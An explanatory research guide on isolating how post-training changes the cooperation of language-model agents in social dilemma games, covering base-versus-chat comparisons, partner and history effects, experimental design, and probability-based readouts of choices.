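# How to isolate the effect of post-training on the social behavior of language-model agents

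## Why a cooperative agent does not show where its cooperation came from

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a written description of a situation and acts on the model's output. Researchers study the social behavior of these agents much as economists study people, by setting up simple games with points or money at stake and counting how often a player takes the action that helps the group. Language models often take that action, in some experiments far more often than people do, but the reason is much less clear.

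Developers build a language-model agent in two phases. Pretraining produces a text predictor, the base model, and post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant or agent. If the finished model cooperates, the habit may come from the pretraining text, from the example answers it was later trained to imitate, or from the preferences and rewards used in the last stages. The cause may also lie outside training. The prompt may have invited cooperation, the partner may have made it profitable, or the model may have misunderstood the game. The cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player picks the game's designated cooperative action, can be the same in all these cases.

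### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, took their payoffs from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1980. A player's own points come first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
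|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each player has a private reason not to cooperate, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

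When the game is repeated, cooperating can earn more than defecting. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever, and each round is followed by another with probability p. Always cooperating earns an expected total of 3/(1−p) and always defecting earns 5 + p/(1−p), so cooperating earns more whenever p is above one half. A purely selfish player would then cooperate too, so a high cooperation rate in long games is weak evidence of goodwill.

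The public-goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each player keeps a unit or puts it in a pool, and the pool grows and is split equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested several returns, including 0.6 to every player for each unit in the pool. At that return, each player in a group of three ends with 1.8 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If one player holds back while the other two contribute, that player ends with 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and the contributors get 1.2 each. Contributing a unit therefore lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the group's total by 0.8.

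Several other games appear in the experiments on post-training:

- Common-pool resource game: players draw on a shared resource, and each unit earns less as total extraction rises.
- Donation game: a player pays a cost to give a benefit to each of the others.
- Volunteer's Dilemma: one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, and every volunteer pays.
- Assurance game: a joint project pays well if enough players join it, and a player who stays out gets a smaller sure payoff.
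- Traveler's Dilemma: players each claim a sum, and the lowest claim earns a bonus at the expense of the higher one.
- Trust game: an investor decides whether to hand over money that then multiplies, and the trustees decide whether to return a share.
- Dictator game: one player divides a sum and the other has to accept.
- Ultimatum game: the receiver may refuse the division.
- Battle of the Sexes: two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing.

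Some experiments also use longer games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Battle of the Sexes is a coordination problem with no temptation to exploit a cooperator, so applying results from it to the prisoner's dilemma requires an argument.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and does not score its social behavior. Still, that text contains many examples of fair dealing and reciprocity, and a model that predicts it well may reproduce them when a prompt describes a similar situation. The text also contains swindlers, price wars and economics textbooks in which the rational player defects, so pretraining could make a model either more or less cooperative.

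Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. It trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts by predicting their tokens. Polite and considerate examples might raise cooperation even if none mentions a game. Examples that follow instructions literally might lower it, because game prompts often ask the player to collect as many points as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to earn high predicted scores. This rewards answers that the raters would approve of. Raters who like generous, conflict-averse answers would favor cooperation, while those who like sharp analysis might favor an answer that correctly names defection as the dominant move.

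Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Its likely effect on cooperation again depends on the preference pairs. A dataset about clear formatting and correct arithmetic, for example, may contain no information about social behavior.

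Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. That reward doesn't measure other people's welfare. The training might lower cooperation by making the model better at finding the move that maximizes its payoff. In repeated games, the same skill might raise cooperation, because a lasting partnership is valuable there. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which recurs in this literature, is a learning algorithm that can use either human preferences or automatic checks. It samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

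### What the early studies of chat models found

The first experiments ran from about 2023 to 2025, on models now several generations old. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent in a meta-analysis of human experiments, according to the review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024).

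*Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) used a sequential version of the game, in which the second player responds to the first player's move, and collected 200 sets of choices from each of two models. GPT-4 opened with cooperation in 88 percent of cases, compared with about 56 percent for people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. After an opponent defected, GPT-4 cooperated 68.5 percent of the time and people 16 percent. GPT-3.5 was just as likely as GPT-4 to cooperate after a defection but opened with cooperation in only 24 percent of cases.

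Results were less consistent in longer games. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Meta's Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than human players had in earlier research. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time unless its opponent always cooperated. Both Llama models were chat versions, which are post-trained, so post-training alone does not guarantee cooperation.

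In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in ten-round games, where it never cooperated again after a single defection by its partner. Bauer and colleagues found the same model family very lenient in a different game with a different prompt.

Some later models also cooperated at high rates. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more than people in all three games tested, and its choices changed little when the payoffs changed. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) report that several open models had cooperation rates above 80 percent in games with changing partners, where people averaged 28.5 percent.

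RLHF was a natural suspect, since its purpose is to make models agreeable to people. Bauer and colleagues named it as a possible source, but next to the pretraining text and the SFT examples, and left the question to later research. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) lists RLHF among the reasons for GPT's humanlike performance in general, which is a broader claim. Akata and colleagues had selfish behavior to explain, and suggested that training on next-token prediction had left GPT-4 short-sighted. All of this is reasonable guesswork. None of these experiments compared a chat model with the base model behind it. (The "base" GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' human experiment is the ordinary chat model without an extra prompting step.)

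In an early paper, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) gave multiple-choice dilemmas to two series of GPT-3 models, one with instruction tuning and one without. Larger models chose more cooperative actions in the instruction-tuned series, while the trend in the other series was mostly flat. The researchers inferred that instruction tuning plays a crucial role. The results suggest this but do not establish it, because they compare how cooperation changes with model size in each series. The largest instruction-tuned models also differ in version, so size and training change together.

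### Prompts, partners and misreadings

Some of the conflict between these results probably comes from the prompts rather than from training, because a cooperation rate measured with a single prompt partly reflects that prompt. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT almost always cooperated in the first round when instructed to be fair, while two players with selfish instructions cooperated less than 10 percent of the time. Subtler wording, such as a cover story about a business meeting, also affects behavior. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 barely distinguished between four different games and followed one strategy that fitted the cover story.

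An agent's partner affects its cooperation at least as much. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40 percent of the time or less, but switched quickly to cooperating once that rate passed 60 or 70 percent. Describing Llama 2 as cooperative or uncooperative therefore makes little sense without specifying its opponent. Cooperation is even harder to interpret when a model plays against copies of itself, because any change to the model also changes its partner.

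Confusion can also look like kindness. When Fontana and colleagues matched Llama 2 with an opponent that always defected, the model sensibly began defecting within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt kept the full record of play, it gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suspect a combination of a preference for positive words and trouble with long prompts. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that in 34 percent of cases GPT-3.5 planned to answer cooperation with defection and defection with cooperation, a pattern that only 6 percent of people showed. Mixed-up action labels might explain this pattern, but a taste for fairness would not.

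Comprehension questions help check whether a model understands the game. Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the rules, the past moves and the running scores, and with the final prompt, accuracy was 80 to 100 percent on most questions. Correct answers do not prove that a model uses the rules when it chooses, but if it fails the questions, that is a good reason to discard its cooperation rate. The scenarios also need checking, because a model gives up nothing by "cooperating" in a story that does not really contain the dilemma. When Chan and colleagues reviewed 20 of their written prisoner's dilemmas, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' majority judgment on 85 percent of them.

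### Three accounts of what post-training does

Suppose a careful experimenter has dealt with all that, and the chat model still cooperates. At least three accounts of post-training remain open.

Post-training may create the cooperation. On this view, the base model has no stable inclination, and the habit of being helpful to a user spreads to other players. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a related idea, that post-training acts as a "cooperative pressure" because models that follow instructions have been rewarded for interactive behavior. Its tests measure whether a model can track a less informed character's false beliefs, not how it plays games, so applying the idea to social dilemmas is still an assumption. If this account is right, cooperation should rise from the base model to its post-trained versions, even when the training data contain no games.

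Post-training may instead restrain a cooperative tendency that the model learned in pretraining. Human text contains examples of cooperation that a model could learn from, and Liu and colleagues report base models that cooperate more than their post-trained versions when agents can see many past rounds. A post-trained model could therefore look generous compared with a human sample and still be less cooperative than its base model. Comparisons with people, which make up most of the early literature, cannot detect this reduction.

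The last possibility is that post-training leaves social inclinations largely unchanged but changes how the model reads and answers the prompt. A base model treats a game description as a document to continue. It may ignore the payoffs, repeat the last label it saw, or pick between two labels more or less at random, which would give a cooperation rate of about 50 percent. Post-training teaches the model to treat the same text as an instruction, which can raise or lower the cooperation rate without changing the model's social inclinations. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues found that asking a model to play a game theorist reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and that the gap between this role and the others widened in later instruction-tuned versions. They took the widening gap as a sign that further tuning had made the models better at playing roles.

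These accounts can all be partly true of the same model. For example, SFT might teach it to understand the game while preference training makes it more generous, and comparing the model before and after post-training would show only the combined effect. But the accounts predict different results when an experimenter varies the training, the prompt and the partner separately.

Five kinds of experiment try to isolate the effect of post-training on social behavior, and each needs repeating on models from several developers. Base–chat comparisons give the same games to a base model and its chat version. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does this with 120 pairs, though it is hard to find a format that both models can answer fairly. Checkpoint comparisons test a base model and the successive versions saved during its later training to find the stage at which behavior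 changes. Fine-tuning ablations start several training runs from the same base model and remove or replace one ingredient, such as the polite examples in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. Competitive training rewards a model for private gain or for beating an opponent and measures how much cooperation remains. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs, to move it toward or away from the assistant persona, the helpful character that a post-trained model adopts by default.

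## Deciding which effect to measure and what to hold fixed

"The effect of post-training on cooperation" can mean three different quantities, and the five designs do not all estimate the same one.

The difference between a released chat model and its base model on the same test estimates the effect of the whole post-training pipeline. This is the right effect to measure for someone who wants to know whether a deployed agent cooperates more than it would have with pretraining alone.

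The effect of one stage is the difference in behavior between the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) just before and after it, such as an SFT checkpoint and the checkpoint that DPO produced from it. This effect depends on the earlier stages. The same preference training might make a model much more generous if its SFT examples were terse, literal answers, but change little if those examples had already made it generous. Developers also tend to change the algorithm, the data and the length of training together from one stage to the next, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

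To estimate the effect of one ingredient, such as a dataset or a reward, an experimenter needs a fine-tuning ablation. For a competitive reward, this means training a second run from the same checkpoint with a neutral reward. Removing an ingredient can also change something else. For example, deleting 10,000 polite examples from an SFT dataset shortens the training, so the control run should replace them with 10,000 other examples.

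Activation steering does not estimate any of these effects, because it involves no training. It can show that a direction in a finished model's activations controls cooperation, but this is only indirect evidence about the training that produced the direction.

Stage effects add up to the pipeline effect. Suppose a base model cooperates 55 percent of the time, its SFT checkpoint 70 percent and the released model 56 percent. The pipeline effect is then 1 percentage point, although SFT added 15 points and later training removed 14. Finding no difference between the base and released models is therefore weak evidence that post-training did nothing.

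### Levels and responses

A cooperation rate is an average over the payoffs, histories and partners that the experimenter chose. Post-training can change both this average and how strongly a model responds to each of those conditions.

Post-training can change how often a model cooperates while barely changing how it responds to the cost of cooperating. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues tested seven lineages, each consisting of a base model and the checkpoints trained from it in sequence. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the SFT checkpoints cooperated on average 27 to 31 percentage points (pp) less than the base models at each of four volunteering costs. But cooperation fell at nearly the same pace in both groups as the cost rose. A straight line through the four rates dropped by 10.2 pp for the SFT checkpoints and 9.8 pp for the base models.

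*SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) directly measured how models respond to their partner. The models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against four computer scripts, two generous and two extortionate. Each script cooperated with a set probability that depended on both players' last moves. Three reasoning models cooperated on average 29 percentage points more with the generous scripts than with the extortionate ones. For two ordinary instruction-tuned models the difference was −3 points, so they treated both kinds of partner about the same. In a separate one-shot test, when the prompt gave no information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated in 60 percent of cases and the instruction-tuned models in 20 percent.

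These differences can't be credited to reasoning training, because the five models come from different families with different base models. Results also vary widely within the groups: Qwen3-8B separated the two kinds of script by 53 percentage points and Olmo-3-7B-Think by only 2. The measures carry over well to checkpoints from a single lineage.

### The interaction contrast

To claim that post-training changed a response, an experimenter has to compare two differences. The result is an interaction contrast. For a change from a short to a long visible history (the past rounds that an agent's prompt shows when it decides), the contrast is

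(tuned, long − tuned, short) − (base, long − base, short).

In an invented example, showing more history lowers cooperation from 60 to 58 percent in the base model and from 80 to 66 percent in the tuned model. The changes are −2 pp and −14 pp, so the contrast is −14 − (−2) = −12 pp. The tuned model cooperates more than the base model in both conditions, by 20 pp with the short history and by 8 pp with the long one. Tuning therefore raised cooperation but also made it fall more when the model saw more history, and a test at one history length could only have found the first effect. *Coopshift* uses the same contrast, with two and forty visible rounds, and finds that longer histories reduce cooperation more after post-training.

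Contrasts are noisier than simple differences because they combine four measured rates instead of two. If each rate has an independent standard error of 2 pp, the standard error is about 2.8 pp for a simple difference and 4 pp for a contrast. Matching the precision of a simple difference takes twice as many games in each of the four conditions. The games also have to be separate runs, because an early defection can affect every later round, so 200 rounds of one game are not 200 independent observations.

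Which of two checkpoints changed more can depend on the scale. A drop in cooperation from 50 to 40 percent is twice as large in percentage points as a drop from 10 to 5 percent. But the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) fall by a third in the first case and by more than half in the second. When two checkpoints start from very different rates, and especially when one is near 0 or 100 percent, it is worth reporting the change on both scales and trusting the comparison only if the two results agree.

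### Separating the agent from its partner

In self-play, copies of one checkpoint play each other, so tuning changes the partner as well as the agent. In a repeated game, it also changes the history that the two produce together. The difference between two self-play rates is therefore a difference between groups, not the effect of tuning on an individual agent's choices.

A two-by-two design separates the parts. The experimenter chooses one player as the focal agent, records only that player's cooperation, and varies the training of the agent and the partner independently. With invented rates:

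| | Base partner | Tuned partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Base focal agent** | 50% | 58% |
| **Tuned focal agent** | 62% | 80% |

Self-play covers only the cells with 50 and 80 percent, a gap of 30 pp. The other two cells come from cross-play, in which different checkpoints play each other. Tuning only the focal agent adds 62 − 50 = 12 pp, and tuning only the partner adds 58 − 50 = 8 pp. The remaining 80 − 62 − 58 + 50 = 10 pp is the interaction, the extra cooperation that appears only when both players are tuned. A model that has learned to return favors could produce this interaction, since it can return favors only when its partner offers them.

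The split depends on the starting point. With a tuned partner, tuning the focal agent raises the rate by 80 − 58 = 22 pp instead of 12. Neither number is the single correct effect, so a report should give all four rates. Researchers who study human couples use a related model with an "actor effect" and a "partner effect". *Application of the dyadic data analysis in behavioral medicine research* illustrates it with infertile couples, where one person's anxiety may affect both their own marital satisfaction and their spouse's.

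A partner can affect the focal agent's choice only through something the focal agent sees. In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves and no messages, the prompt contains nothing that the partner did, so changing the partner cannot change the focal agent's choice. Such games avoid partner effects, but they also exclude reciprocity. When agents can see each other's moves or messages, each can influence the other. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports that training only the target agent in a conversation also helped its untrained partner reach the partner's own goals. An experimenter who records only the focal agent would miss the partner's improvement.

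### Choosing the partners

Cross-play is one way to control the partner. A script or a prepared record of past play gives tighter control, but each step away from live interaction loses something.

| Arrangement | What it holds fixed | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Rules and prompts | Control: agent, partner and history change together |
| Cross-play with one reference model | The partner's weights | Some control: the two players still create the history together, and results may hold only for that partner |
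| Scripted partner | The partner's decision rule | Realism: few real partners follow a simple rule |
| Fixed history | Every past move in the prompt | Feedback: the choice has no consequences, and the record may be one the model would never have produced |

Self-play suits questions about groups of identical agents, which a company might well deploy, but it is a poor way to rank models. In a hidden-role game where a minority of werewolves hides among villagers, *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89 percent of games against other models but 37 percent in self-play, where the villagers were also GPT-5-mini. Self-play can also change comparisons between training methods. In self-play, a method in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) raised success on social tasks by 6.39 points over the base model, but its lead over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning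 algorithm, was 1.11 points, smaller than against a frozen partner.

Cross-play in groups of more than two also requires choosing how many agents of each kind take part. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced two arrangements. In "resident" mode the agents under test outnumber unfamiliar background players, and in "visitor" mode they are the minority. The score leaves out the background players' returns. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues used both modes in a contest for language-model agents, so that they could assign credit for cooperation to the agent under test (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025). A study of post-training could place one tuned agent in a group of base models, and one base model in a group of tuned agents.

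A scripted partner may still react to the agent, so two checkpoints that make different first moves can soon face different histories. Showing every checkpoint the same fixed histories removes that difference. In one part of *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues wrote seven patterns of past play, such as everyone cooperating or only the focal player cooperating, put the same records into every checkpoint's prompt and asked for a single decision. In another part, they drew equal numbers of saved records from games between SFT checkpoints and games between later ones, which guards against testing one checkpoint only on histories typical of the other.

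Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended the idea by having each model write a strategy in words and then translate it into code, which the researchers could run exhaustively on opponent histories. This gives a very complete picture of the strategy, but a plan written in advance may not match what the model would do round by round.

Fixed histories and live games work best together. If a tuned checkpoint responds differently than the untuned one to the same fixed history, the difference comes from the checkpoint. Live games then show whether that difference grows or disappears once partners react to it.

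### How more history can reduce cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, showed how much a cooperation rate can depend on the number of past rounds included in the prompt. They tested seven open models on the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust game. Two or three copies of a model played for up to 500 rounds, with the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds shown in their prompts. The researchers ran each combination three times. In the prompts, they told the agents that there was a 99 percent chance of another round and that they should aim for long-term reward, and asked them to reason before choosing.

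In theory more history should help, or at least do no harm, because players can reward cooperation and punish defection only if they know what happened. The step from no history to two rounds did raise cooperation in most cases. Beyond that, the researchers found that it declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and they named this decline the memory curse. Some of their cooperation rates, in percent:

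| Game and model | 0 rounds | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trust, Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Trust, Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 34.8 |

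The effect varied widely across the 18 cases. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, while Mistral-7B's fell by only 3 percentage points in the Trust game when the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. Long histories also made the results less stable. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout's contribution rate in the public-goods game had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across runs, so three runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

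The follow-up experiments show how to change one thing at a time. In one, the researchers paired an agent that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80, which is a focal-by-partner design that varies memory instead of training. In the Trust game, the long-memory copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 percentage points less than its short-memory partner. In another, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record matters, and prompt length alone does not explain the collapse in cooperation.

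Removing the reasoning step also often helped. In the Trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 100 percent when it answered directly. But in the public-goods game, Gemma-3-12B did better with reasoning. Without it, the model earned the free-riding payoff at almost every history length.

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public-goods game. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 percent in the Trust game, which was not in the training data. They selected the examples by reasoning style, not by action, but 98 percent ended in cooperation, so the experiment can't fully separate learning to think ahead from learning to cooperate. A matching run on cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning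 would help isolate the effect of that reasoning.

A comparison of base and tuned models should therefore include history length as a variable. Two experimenters could test the same pair of checkpoints and disagree about which one cooperates more if one shows the models two rounds of history and the other shows them 40.

### One defector and its partners

The partner can matter even more than the length of the record. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran 50-round prisoner's dilemma games between four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. They used the usual payoffs, labeled the actions Cooperate and Defect, and ran each of the 12 ordered pairings of different models ten times. Much of the paper is an internal analysis of the 8B model, but this cross-play experiment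 does not depend on that analysis.

They summarized each game by its distance from mutual defection. If the two players cooperate at rates *a* and *b*, the distance is √(2*a*² + 2*b*²), which is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. When asked for an action without any reasoning, each of the three larger models scored exactly 2.00 in self-play, as did every pairing of two different larger models. The 8B model scored 0.04 in self-play. When it played a larger model, it defected and the larger model defected in response. The distance in those games was between 0.07 and 0.09, so neither player cooperated in more than about 6 percent of rounds.

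In a two-by-two table of these results, the 8B model takes the place of "base" and a larger model takes the place of "tuned". The focal agent cooperates about 2 percent of the time when both players are 8B models, at most about 6 percent when exactly one is larger, and 100 percent when both are. At least 90 of the 98 points between the self-play rates are therefore interaction, meaning they appear only when both players are larger models. These models differ in size and sometimes in family, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of post-training. But if a tuned checkpoint and its base model produced the same pattern, the measured effect of tuning would be about 98 points in self-play and at most about 4 points against a base partner.

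Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the collapse as contagious in mixed populations. That is an extrapolation, because their games had only two players. The memory curse study offers some support, since adding long-memory agents to its three-player public-goods games lowered the group's earnings. The effect of mixing agents also depends on the game. In Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found preliminary evidence that teams with one stronger model and one or more weaker ones score between the two models' self-play results. Nobody in Hanabi gains by defecting, so a weak partner lowers the score without causing retaliation.

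The collapse also depends on the prompt. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos relabeled the actions Circle and Square and presented the game as a neutral task, the larger models' cooperation in self-play dropped from 100 percent to between 36 and 52 percent, while the 8B model's rose from 2 to 72 percent, with large variation between runs. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B defected against a copy of itself even under the original labels. Which player a model is assigned to be can matter too. In Battle of the Sexes, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the first player's preferred outcome, which was also listed first in the prompt.

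### What to fix in advance

With this many choices, an experimenter who tries several and reports the most striking will usually find something. Twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. It is best to write down the following before running any of the models in the comparison:

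- Games: which ones, whether one-shot or repeated, how many rounds, and what the prompt tells the players about when the game ends. Adding a coordination game such as Battle of the Sexes helps to tell a change in cooperation from a change in general competence.
- Payoffs: several values per game, so that a response to incentives is measurable. *Coopshift* used 84 combinations of payoffs and group size across seven games.
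- Prompts: the exact wording, the action labels and their order, the number of visible rounds, whether the model reasons first, the sampling temperature and the treatment of unusable answers. At least one version should have neutral labels.
- Partners: self-play, a named reference checkpoint, a script or a fixed record, with every pairing run in both seats.
- Primary outcome: one number that will decide the main question, either a difference in level or an interaction contrast, with the number of independent runs behind it. The plan should also state whose actions count and how to average them. In *Coopshift*'s Trust game, for instance, the investor makes up a third of the cooperation rate and the two trustees the other two thirds, so a change in the trustees alone could look like a change in trust.

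## Getting comparable answers from base and chat models

A test may not measure the same thing in a base model and its chat version, even with the games, partners and history length fixed in advance, because the same prompt can be a different task for each model.

When a prompt describes a prisoner's dilemma and ends with "Which option do you choose?", a chat model will usually name an option. A base model continues the prompt as a document, so it may instead write a second question, instructions for the next participant or commentary. If the experimenter's script counts any letter A in this text as cooperation, the resulting cooperation rate is nearly meaningless.

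Even if the base model names an option, it may favor the letter A or whichever option comes first, regardless of the payoffs, as some base checkpoints do. Chat models have similar biases, so the two models' cooperation rates can differ just because their biases differ.

The chat template, the special tokens that mark the system, user and assistant turns, adds another difference. A chat model normally receives every prompt in this template, so leaving it out for both models gives the chat model an unfamiliar format, while using it for both does the same to the base model. If each model gets its usual format, the prompts differ as well as the weights. The experimenter should therefore run all four combinations of model and format to see whether the difference between the models depends on the format.

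### Two ways to read a choice

The experimenter can let the model write and then look for an action in the text. Deployed agents act this way, and the method leaves room for reasoning and works with models whose internal probabilities are not public. But some answers are unusable, and base models produce these more often.

Discarding unusable answers can bias the result. Suppose a base model cooperates in 40 of 100 runs, defects in 20 and writes something irrelevant in the other 40. It cooperated in 67 percent of the usable runs, but its rate over all 100 could be from 40 to 80 percent, depending on what it would have done in the rest. Discarding bad text is more defensible in research on style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and chat models continue the same human-written openings, kept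 only continuations of similar length to the original, and screened out degenerate base-model text. That made their test harder to pass, because they compared each chat text with a base text chosen for being readable. In a game, the same screening may select the runs in which the base model happened to imitate a cooperative player.

Sampling settings can also create or hide a gap between base and chat models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Llama-3-70B and its chat version on science and mathematics exam questions. With fairly cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, and only the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability), the base model scored 78.0 percent and the chat model 78.5. At temperature 1 with every token allowed, they scored 63.5 and 75.9. Changing only the sampling settings widened the gap from half a point to more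 than 12 points.

The alternative is to skip the writing and read the probabilities that the model gives to its next token. The experimenter ends the prompt exactly where the action label should come, runs the model once, and computes

p(cooperate) = P(C) / [P(C) + P(D)]

where P(C) and P(D) are the probabilities of the two action tokens. This needs no sampling and gives the same number every time. The labels should be single tokens, because a label made of several tokens needs the product of their probabilities, which tends to be lower for longer labels.

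The division hides the total probability of the two actions. If P(C) is 0.54 and P(D) is 0.36, the formula gives 60 percent. It also gives 60 percent if they are 0.03 and 0.02, although the model would then write something else 95 percent of the time. The second result is also more sensitive to small changes. Moving one percentage point of probability from defection to cooperation raises the first result from 60 to 61 percent, but the second from 60 to 80 percent. An experimenter should therefore always report the sum P(C) + P(D), called the probability mass on the action tokens, and set a minimum for it.

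The end of the prompt has a large effect on how much probability a model puts on the action tokens. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* ended its prompts with an unfinished line of JSON, a common data format, that stopped just before the value of "decision". With this ending, the action tokens held about 90 percent of the probability. When the ending was replaced with "Answer:" or just "I", their share fell below 10 percent. Chat models can also put little probability on the action tokens. In one of the study's games, the chat version of Gemma-3-27B, prompted in its own template, put less than 1 percent there, compared with 92 percent for the base version.

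### A comparison of 120 pairs

The same study is the largest comparison of base and chat models on strategic games. It covers 120 pairs from 23 model families and 10,050 decisions by people in four kinds of multi-round game:

- Bargaining (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round, and the person accepts or rejects.
- Persuasion (3,180): over 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product of high or low quality, and the person decides whether to buy.
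- Negotiation (1,182): a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and the person accepts, rejects or leaves for an outside option.
- Matrix games (3,900): ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or Battle of the Sexes, from the human experiment by Akata and colleagues.

For each decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the record of play up to that point, and used the formula above to get a probability for the person's next choice. They computed the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison for that pair and game family.

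They dropped a pair from a game family if either model put an average of less than 80 percent of its probability on the action tokens, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3. That left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. With each model in its usual format, the base model won 213 and the chat model 22. Base models won in all four game families, by 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the matrix games.

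Base models still won without the filters, by 380 comparisons to 100, though the filters made the result look stronger. The result also held when both models received the same format. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with the chat template. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one that told the player to be selfish and one that reversed the order of "accept" and "reject". The study's significance levels are less informative because they were calculated as if the comparisons were independent, even though Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs and some pairs share a model.

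The result reversed when there were no earlier rounds. On 2,416 one-shot matrix games, with about 93,000 human decisions, chat models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Chat models also won 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player. Even in multi-round bargaining, chat models won 61 to 32 in the first round, while base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

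The researchers attribute this to a normative bias, meaning that post-training shifts predictions from what people do toward what they ought to do. To support this, they compared both kinds of models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Chat models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices followed the equilibrium fairly well in these simple games, so leaning toward it improved the chat models' predictions.

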